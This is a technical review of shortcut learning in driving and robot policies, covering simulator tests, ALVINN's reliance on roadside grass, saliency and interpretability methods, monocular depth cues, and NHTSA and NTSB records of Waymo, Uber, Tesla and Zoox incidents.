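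Both simulator-trained policies later steered real cars. Over about two months, 500 users made 47,047 trips with the shifted-image policy and 40,026 with the world-model policy. The system was engaged for 48% of the distance with the first and 52% with the second. These figures show that people found both policies usable, but engagement also depends on which roads they drove and how much they trusted the system. The researchers do not report crashes or how often drivers had to take over. A conventional cruise-control system handled speed, so the trial tested only steering.

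### Turns that fail by a few degrees

Recent models still do much better on recordings than when they drive. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 turns from AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators built from real driving data. The table shows four models' scores on the first version of NAVSIM and the share of turns they completed in each simulator.

| Driver | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
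|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On turns in NAVSIM, 86–95% of these models' plans succeeded even under a stricter rule, but those plans started from a human driver's positions. In AlpaSim, garage's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when they started from the human's positions, and in 12% when they started from garage's own positions.

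Small heading errors inside the junction caused many of the failures. The researchers took turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance. The models then failed between a fifth and a third of the turns, but only when the car was rotated to one particular side, which differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. In another test, the researchers corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. The models then completed 36 of 71 turns they had previously failed, compared with 3 when the researchers applied the same angle in a random direction.

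These tests show that heading errors matter, but they don't show that the models used heading as a cue for where to go. Unlike the warehouse robot, the models may have correctly identified where to go but failed to straighten the car.

Gao and colleagues also retrained openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for such turns. They trained only the 5% of its parameters outside the image network. Training on recordings raised its success on AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%. They then let it drive in AlpaSim while a teacher supplied the correct action for the situations it reached, which raised success to 76%. Together, the two stages also raised success from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, neither of which was used for training.

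Adding recovery data afterwards helped less. The researchers pushed the car off course during turns and trained the model to return. The retrained model recovered from 23 of 27 deliberate disturbances, compared with 14 for a model trained for just as long without the new data, but it did no better on ordinary turns. The six recovery runs that worked well in the warehouse had started from the policy's own mistakes, which may explain the difference.

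### How well recordings predict driving

Scores on recordings can help predict how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between their NAVSIM scores and their closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, which uses CARLA. Some methods still ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Those that gave up progress for safety ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly. For general image-and-text models, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports weaker correlations of 0.42 to 0.66 between three kinds of open-loop ability and closed-loop driving.

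Results on one closed-loop test do not necessarily predict results on another, either. WA-JEPA completed the most turns on HUGSIM but was among the worst on AlpaSim. Five models in the *LaWanle* comparison each did best on the simulator where their developers had trained them or reported results. They completed 64% of turns there on average, compared with 36% elsewhere.

A gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores is therefore not enough to diagnose a shortcut. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives other reasons the scores may disagree. Open-loop scores may penalise a reasonable path that differs from the human's, and recorded traffic usually does not react to the car. Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator and on the controller that carries out the plan.

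Cao and colleagues found little sign in the second version of NAVSIM that unrealistic images were another reason for these failures. The planner LTF, which had trained only on real images, scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images of the same views. Its score fell to 44.2 on artificial images from positions around the human driver's later position. The change of position apparently mattered much more than the artificial rendering. This result does not rule out a problem with unrealistic images at comma.ai, where the policy trained on images with artefacts and could learn to use them.

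### Cameras or motion history

Driving VLAs combine camera images with the car's recent motion, and several recent studies suggest that they respond too little to the images. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) tested image-and-text models, including driving VLAs, on questions about the car's own motion. Every model did better when it received the motion data explicitly, and the researchers conclude that the models bypass the images when reasoning about motion.

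Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested whether this affects driving in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In matched CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane, 58.1% of its plans ran into the obstacle. The model often mentioned the obstacle in its written reasoning.

The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. In one test, a car ahead either kept moving or stopped. In the 24 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid the stopped car, it slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13 of them. It never hit a car that kept moving.

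To find out what determined the plans, the researchers removed one input at a time in 120 recorded scenes. Removing the motion history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In a separate set of unusual scenes, such as roadworks and dense crowds, the ratio was about twelve. Relative to the motion history, the cameras had much more influence on steering than on forward movement, so the model did use them.

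The matched scenes are better evidence of a shortcut than the ratios, because they show directly that the obstacle changed the plan too little. The ratios alone do not prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Any planner needs to know the car's speed to predict how far it will travel, so removing that information should change the plan a great deal.

The model could also plan a stop. When Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to adjust the plan as the model generated it, collisions in the 24 braking scenes fell from 13 to zero. The model's written reasoning had much less effect on the plan. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of written reasoning that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

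Another model, Senna, planned to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, but changing its reported speed did affect its braking. Removing the motion input may not solve the problem, because VaVAM, which receives only video, collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same closed-loop scenes and left the road in most runs. The three models differ in many other ways, so their failures may not have the same cause.

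*VLG-Drive* (2026) reports a NAVSIM score of 87.85 for a planner retrained without its written motion history. That planner could still infer motion from images from three different times. A good NAVSIM score also does not show that it would brake for an unexpected obstacle. Ordinary recordings rarely test this because human drivers usually avoid such situations. Using strict criteria, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

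## Looking inside the network for the cue it uses

Blanking a camera shows whether a driving model needs its images, but not which part of the image it uses. To find that out, researchers examine the trained network's connections, mark the pixels that influence its output, or alter an image and record how the network's internal values change. Pomerleau was already inspecting a steering network in this way around 1990.

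### ALVINN and the grass beside the road

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) introduced a small neural network that steered a vehicle along a road. Later versions learned by behaviour cloning within minutes, while a person drove. A coarse camera image fed four hidden (internal) units, which fed 30 outputs representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau also shifted and rotated the images to show the road from off-centre positions, which gave the network data on how to recover from them.

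Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a version of the network trained on about two miles of divided highway. The left side was always grass, which appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The triangle grew when the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how far to turn right. Pomerleau plotted the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and found large ones in the upper corners. The network made little use of the centre and bottom of the image.

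He then tested it on 180 new images, 32 of which showed a guardrail on the left. The average steering error more than doubled on the guardrail images. On the road, the network drove only about four miles. It swerved slightly when cars passed, then sharply at a bridge where concrete barriers had replaced the grass, so the safety driver had to take over.

Adding random noise to every pixel during training made the network worse, because the noise hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible. Pomerleau had more success with structured noise. Three of every four times the network was shown a training image, a program first changed one connected region of it, usually near an upper corner. The program might recolour the grass or add a shape resembling a passing car.

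The retrained network had small weights in the corners, and it steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the others. It drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, crossed the bridge that had stopped the earlier version, and failed only when the road's width changed.

The evidence that the first network relied on the roadside is strong, because the weights suggested that cue and making it unreliable in training removed the fault. The guardrail images alone are weaker evidence, because a guardrail adds a bright new object as well as hiding the grass.

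Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have helped. Bridges are rare, so a network can lower its total error by using the grass everywhere else, even if it makes large errors at bridges. For the same reason, a policy can learn to ignore its instructions when junctions are rare.

Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), based partly on an interview with Pomerleau, retells the bridge incident but places it during drives through city streets. Like the thesis, it attributes the failure to the network's reliance on grass. It reports that he found this cause by testing the network's responses to various images, whereas the thesis explains the failure mainly from the weights.

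The fault was in one network, not in every version of ALVINN. Another network, trained on a wooded bicycle path, could drive the path in the opposite direction and in weather that was not in its training data, so it had not memorized the sequence of turns. But networks trained without snow failed in snow, which made the surroundings brighter than the road instead of darker.

### From weights to a unit's contribution

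Weight plots are hard to read, so Pomerleau developed a method he called sensitivity analysis. He showed roads at many positions and angles to a network and recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded. He then multiplied each response by the unit's weight to the correct steering output to get the unit's contribution to that output.

For example, a unit with a response of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 contributes +0.4, so it supports the correct direction although both numbers are negative. Some units seemed to work against the correct output for nearly every road. Pomerleau found that these units suppressed wrong steering directions, which their responses alone would not have shown.

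The analysis could also expose gaps in training. One network had trained on a road with no left turns. Its weight plot looked normal, but the analysis showed that the network strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn. The method works only if the researcher chooses the relevant feature in advance and can vary it smoothly, as with the position of a road.

### The tank detector

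A much better-known story has no such record to support it. In the story, the army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work until someone notices that the photographer took the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty versions of the tank story. They differ on whether the tanks were American or Soviet, and on whether the network detected clouds, the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. None leads back to an original study. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus printed the story in 1992 and called it a legend. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace the story, ruled out one candidate dataset because it came after the story was already in print.

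The tank story may have grown out of a question asked at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled that, about fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* connects this talk to work that Kanal and Randall published in 1964, but the connection is a guess. Their paper reports no such failure, and an earlier report from the project describes image processing that removed overall brightness.

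The essay also argues that such failures are uncommon in practice. That may be true of large image classifiers, but it fits poorly with the mapping systems that lost more than half their score on unfamiliar streets.

### How a saliency map is computed

Modern networks have too many weights to plot and read, so researchers often use saliency maps instead. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the most common approach in computer vision uses gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the change in the network's output divided by a very small change in that pixel.

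Suppose a tiny network calculates how far to turn right, s, from the brightness of three pixels, which show the roadside (r), a lane marking (l) and the sky (k):

s = 3 × max(0, r − 0.5) + 0.5 × l + 0 × k

In one image, r is 0.8, l is 0.6 and k is 0.9, so s = 0.9 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.2. Each pixel's saliency is the change in s when that pixel's brightness is raised by 0.01, divided by 0.01.

| Pixel | Brightness | Output after raising it by 0.01 | Saliency |
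|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | 0.8 | 1.230 | 3 |
| Lane marking | 0.6 | 1.205 | 0.5 |
| Sky | 0.9 | 1.200 | 0 |

The map would show the roadside as brightest, which is correct for this image. In a second image, the roadside's brightness is 0.4. The first term is zero and stays zero after a small change in brightness, so the roadside's saliency is also zero, but raising the brightness to 0.8 would add 0.9 to the turn. A gradient map shows the effect of small changes to one image, so it can miss a cue that affects the output only when the cue changes a lot.

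The survey found no notable use of gradient maps in end-to-end driving. Driving researchers more often used a faster method called VisualBackProp, which NVIDIA developed for PilotNet, a network that steers from a forward-facing camera. It combines the activations, or response strengths, of the layers that process the image:

1. For each layer, average the activations of all its filters at each position.
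2. Enlarge the deepest layer's averages to the size of the layer before it, and multiply the two position by position.
3. Repeat until the result is the size of the camera image.

If the deepest layer averages 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and the layer before it has values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 from left to right, the products are 0.45, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.06. The leftmost position is brightest because both layers respond there.

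This calculation leaves out the final layers, which turn the image features into a steering angle. The map could therefore mark a region as important even if it hardly affects the steering. Bojarski and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* by moving parts of the image sideways. Moving the regions the map had marked changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving everything else had much less effect.

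The marked regions included lane markings, road edges and other cars. The test shows that PilotNet steered by these regions as a group, but not how much each kind of object contributed.

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, used similar maps to compare lane-keeping networks. Their compact network had 19 control neurons and was an early form of the liquid networks that later flew drones. Its maps mainly highlighted the road ahead, while those of a conventional network highlighted more of the roadside. This suggests that the conventional network had a habit like ALVINN's, but doesn't establish it, because the roadside also shows where the road goes, and in the drone flights a map could highlight the target even when the drone missed it.

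### Maps that persuade without explaining

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reveals little about what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and computed the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps made with guided backpropagation barely changed, so they were mostly tracing edges in the picture.

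Road images have strong edges at lane markings and kerbs, so a saliency map that only traced edges would highlight what an engineer hopes to see. Using only methods that pass the check would not guarantee that a map identifies the right cue, because passing shows only that the map depends on the trained weights.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers that demonstrably relied on a planted signal, then tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations did this poorly, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Saliency methods also sometimes pointed to a planted signal in networks that did not use it.

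In other cases, inspection has revealed the cue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. Its makers had trained it badly on purpose, and almost everyone who saw explanations of its decisions worked out what was wrong. Another study found a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark.

Unlike snow and watermarks, many spatial cues are not visible in a definite part of the picture. When a robot turns slightly, the whole view shifts, so no group of pixels shows its heading. The researchers confirmed the warehouse robot's habit of continuing a turn by swapping images between runs. A saliency map would probably not have exposed this habit.

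### Depth from height in the frame

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, changed the images directly instead of using the maps. They argued that listing the features a network is sensitive to does not fully explain its behaviour. They studied four published networks that estimate the distance to everything in a single photograph. The networks had been trained on KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a car.

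A network could judge the distance Z to a car in two ways. If it knows the car's true height H, it can use the car's height in the image, h:

Z = f × H / h

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Alternatively, it can use the point where the car touches the road. If the camera is Y metres above flat ground, and that point is y − y₀ pixels below the horizon, then:

Z = f × Y / (y − y₀)

In ordinary pictures the two methods agree, because a more distant car looks smaller and appears higher in the frame. To separate them, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of some KITTI images and pasted them into others at one to three times their original distance. They changed both the size and position of each car in one set of images, only the position in another, and only the size in a third.

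When only the position changed, all four networks still estimated the distance roughly correctly. Their estimates did not change when only the size changed. The networks had different designs and training methods, so their similar results in this cue-conflict test suggest that the effect was not an accident of one design. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* later reproduced the original results for one of them, MonoDepth.

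Judging distance by height in the frame works well as long as the camera stays level and at a constant height. When the camera tilts, everything moves up or down in the picture. A network could correct for this by finding the horizon, but these networks corrected for it only partly. In unaltered KITTI images, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's distance estimates moved by about 6 pixels for every 10 pixels the true horizon moved. In a second test, the researchers imitated a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees by cropping the images at different heights. The implied horizon then moved by about 7 pixels for every 10, according to the preprint by van Dijk and de Croon, and the estimated distances to obstacles shifted too. The networks also underestimated sideways tilt.

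The formula shows how much this could matter. If a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels is 1.5 metres above the road, a car 30 metres ahead meets the road 700 × 1.5 / 30 = 35 pixels below the horizon. Tilting the camera down by one degree moves everything in the image up by about 12 pixels.

| Camera | Correction for tilt | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Level | not needed | 30 m |
| One degree down | none | 46 m |
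| One degree down | 71% of the shift | 33 m |
| One degree up | none | 22 m |

A car's nose dips when it brakes, so a vehicle braking for an obstacle could overestimate the distance to it. The problem is worse for a drone, which tilts by many degrees to accelerate and also changes its height. If a drone climbed to 3 metres while the network still estimated distances for a camera height of 1.5 metres, a car 30 metres ahead would seem to be 15 metres away. These figures are illustrations, since van Dijk and de Croon tested the networks only on road images.

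They also examined how MonoDepth detects obstacles. When they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the network's depth map showed empty road in their place. Removing colour from the KITTI images hardly affected the network's accuracy, so colour was not the main reason it missed them. The network still detected a car when the researchers removed its middle, but not when they removed its bottom and side edges.

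The researchers suspected that the network relied on the dark shadow under a car, which almost every car in KITTI has. When they gave a simple shape a black lower edge at least 13 pixels thick, the network's distance estimate was within 10% of its estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect, although it contrasted with the road about as much. When they added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, the network detected both, though only the lower part of the fridge.

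A depth network has no goal to ignore, so its reliance on height in the frame isn't strictly a spatial shortcut, but a policy that uses the network's depth estimates inherits their errors. Van Dijk and de Croon could not say whether this reliance came from too little variety in the training images or from the design of convolutional networks. Training with images from tilted cameras would help decide between these explanations.

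### Editing features inside a VLA

Researchers can also change a newer model's internal values while it runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to concepts such as speed and direction. They changed a robot arm's movements by strengthening these patterns, without retraining the model.

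Others use sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as many features, with only a few active at once, so that each is easier to interpret. Gerigk and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found internal features associated with memorized movements in VLAs. In a navigation model, such a feature could be evidence of a remembered route, especially if suppressing it made the robot respond to its goal again.

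Gerigk and colleagues looked for the point at which a visual cue takes over. They studied the camera-position shortcut in robot arms. For each trial that set the camera position against the instruction, they took the internal values from which the model computes its action, h. They compared these with the average values for the instructed task, c_task, and for the task that matched the camera position, c_cue:

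action margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If the model's internal state, h, is 6 units from the average for the instructed task and 2 units from the average for the task suggested by the camera position, and the two averages are 5 units apart, the margin is (6 − 2) / 5 = 0.8. A positive margin means h is closer to the task suggested by the camera position. Across 21 combinations of model and camera arrangement, models with higher margins also followed the cue more often (rank correlation 0.83).

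They then blocked the model's access to the image or the instruction one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. In early layers, the image moved the model's internal state towards the cue. In SmolVLA, which resisted this shortcut, the instruction moved it back in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, the instruction had only a weak corrective effect or moved the state further towards the cue.

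This led to a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, an additional network is trained to identify the task from the image features alone, while the image-processing part of the model is trained to make this harder. The camera position becomes a less reliable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes a relatively better one. The researchers compared task scrubbing with penalising the model for attending to the image. The table shows how often each model followed the camera position in these trials.

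| Model | No remedy | Task scrubbing | Attention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 28% | 79% |

Scrubbing raised π0's success in these trials from 0% to 48%. It was less reliable for π0.5. One of three trained copies still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success under the original training conditions fell from 66% to 45%. The method also needs task labels, and the researchers tested it only with pairs of tasks on robot arms.

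The attention penalty gave the instruction over 90% of the influence on the models' internal values, by the researchers' own measure, yet π0 and π0.5 still mostly followed the camera position. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the scrubbed models' image features, even in those that no longer acted on that information. Finding a cue inside a network therefore doesn't show that the cue controls the robot. A map or an internal feature can suggest which cue to test, but confirming that the robot uses it requires changing the cue.

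## Recalls, investigations and crash reports

Outsiders can rarely change a cue in a vehicle already in service, so they rely on public recall reports, defect investigations and crash reports. These describe faults on real roads but seldom show whether a fault came from a trained network, a rule an engineer wrote, or a stored map. A commercial self-driving system may use all three. If a car drives into a closed lane, its network may have learned that the lane is usually open, or its map may list the lane as open.

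Most of the US records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. A manufacturer that decides on a recall writes and files a "Part 573" report (named after the regulation that requires it), which NHTSA then publishes. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in the reports for four recent recalls by Waymo and Zoox, which both run driverless taxis, although one of the reports explains the cause elsewhere.

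### Robotaxis in freeway construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars entered lanes under construction on 18 May by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

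A layout shortcut could have caused the Phoenix events. A freeway ramp is open on most days, so a network that learned to follow the usual lanes and ignore temporary signs would nearly always be right. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For Phoenix, it mentions only the failure to recognise the closures, which could have come from a learned shortcut, a weak sign detector or an outdated map.

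Waymo does not specify which of the two faults occurred in the Bay Area. If the cars drove between cones to avoid another hazard, they were departing from the usual layout, which counts against a layout shortcut. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of these cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" near a lane merge. The car could have been responding to several hazards at once, or it could have lost track of the lanes. A learned shortcut has not been established in either city.

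Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. The Bay Area events came four weeks later. It is unclear from Waymo's report whether the improvements had not reached those cars or did not work for that kind of closure. The committee restricted freeway driving again the day after the Bay Area events, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June.

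The original recall report, filed on 17 June, describes the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction zones in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June every affected car had the new software. Because Waymo made these changes at once, nobody could tell from a fall in such events which fault had caused them.

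### Floods and school buses

Another Waymo recall shows that a car's behaviour can be a misleading guide to what it has detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be impassable but only slowed down. A bystander would probably have assumed that it had not detected the flood.

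Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary measure, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. These measures lower the risk but don't change what a car does when it reaches a flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

A recall over school buses comes with a much fuller explanation. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software:

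1. An existing feature was meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles.
2. A software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the system sometimes concluded that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then moved off to get out of the way.

Waymo said that the cars did stop and explained why they then left, so their behaviour need not mean that they had never properly learned what a stop arm means. Nothing in the explanation points to a spatial cue, and Waymo did not say there whether the prediction method is a trained network.

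Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo cars received 12 citations for this behaviour but hit nobody. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's record of how it had classified the woman and where it had expected her to go, a kind of detail that few public crash records include.

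NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software predicted movement:

1. It classified each detected object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other".
2. It usually assigned the object a goal that suited its class and position. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
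3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict a path.
4. If the classification changed, it discarded the tracking history.

The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still use a pedestrian's observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

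| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
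| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways across the road. This may not fully explain the wrong predictions, because the record shows no change of class from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, yet the software kept predicting that she would travel along the lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assumed for a bicycle than to about a second of observed movement.

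The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was also designed not to brake hard if this would only make a collision less severe. The car struck her at 39 mph.

Uber's software used location to predict what a person would do, much as a policy with a spatial shortcut uses it to decide where to go. The NTSB attributes this to the system's design, which did not allow for jaywalking, so the case is only analogous to a learned shortcut. Hand-written and learned assumptions can both fail when people cross somewhere unusual. A hand-written one is easier to correct once someone finds it, because Uber could add "crossing the road here" to a pedestrian's possible goals,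 whereas a trained network has no such list to edit.

The cause of the misclassification is less clear. NTSB also gives the missing crosswalk as a reason the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but its description of the software implies that people away from crosswalks could receive that label. A trained classifier might have associated pedestrians with crosswalks, or the bicycle at her side might have caused the error, but neither explanation is established. Uber later simulated the crash with new software. It could have tested the first explanation by running the old software in a simulation with the same woman and bicycle at a crosswalk, but NTSB describes no such test.

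Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them to watch for jaywalkers. The city counted 66 pedestrians on this stretch of road on one day in June 2018, although a musical event nearby probably raised the number. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Operators may have prevented such crashes by taking over, which would have kept the fault out of the crash statistics.

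The operator or Volvo's built-in emergency braking could still have prevented the death. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Volvo's braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

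Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. By then its software treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber made several changes together, the simulation can't show which one would have saved her.

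### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes by March 2026. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The number of vehicles covered rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* adds that the agency was checking whether six more crashes were related.

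The alleged defect is that FSD fails to warn drivers when visibility is too poor for its cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Tesla added a degradation detection system that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

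Glare and fog hide information, so these failures seem more likely to come from FSD not detecting what was ahead than from a lighting shortcut. A shortcut would require the light itself to affect the car's path or speed, for example if FSD had learned to treat a bright, featureless view as an empty road. NHTSA's published documents don't report a test for this, so a lighting shortcut has not been established.

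In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to train and test two versions of its degradation detection system. NHTSA also requests sample training data and counts of correct, false and missed detections. If such examples are rare, that would support distribution shift as an explanation, though it would not identify a cue. The public may never see the answers, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential.

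NHTSA's other questions concern false alarms. It asks why Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems. Uber had added its one-second delay because of a similar worry about false alarms.

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. The company began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency and seven months after the crash. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the effect of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation almost a year later, it still did not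 know which cars had this feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had also written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In its letter, NHTSA asks the company to justify or correct that statement.

The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's 24 questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

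### A fire scene hidden by smoke

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, recalled its fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 after one drove into the scene of a fire. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke on 20 June that hid the emergency scene. It entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it backwards, and emergency responders put out cones to block two of the three lanes.

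Zoox notes that there were no cones around the scene when the vehicle arrived. The software may therefore rely on a shortcut, recognising a closed road mainly by its cones. But the smoke may have hidden everything else that could have identified the scene. Zoox investigated the root cause but does not disclose it in the report, so the shortcut is unconfirmed. An experiment could separate the two explanations by repeating the approach with cones but no smoke, and with fire engines in plain view but no cones.

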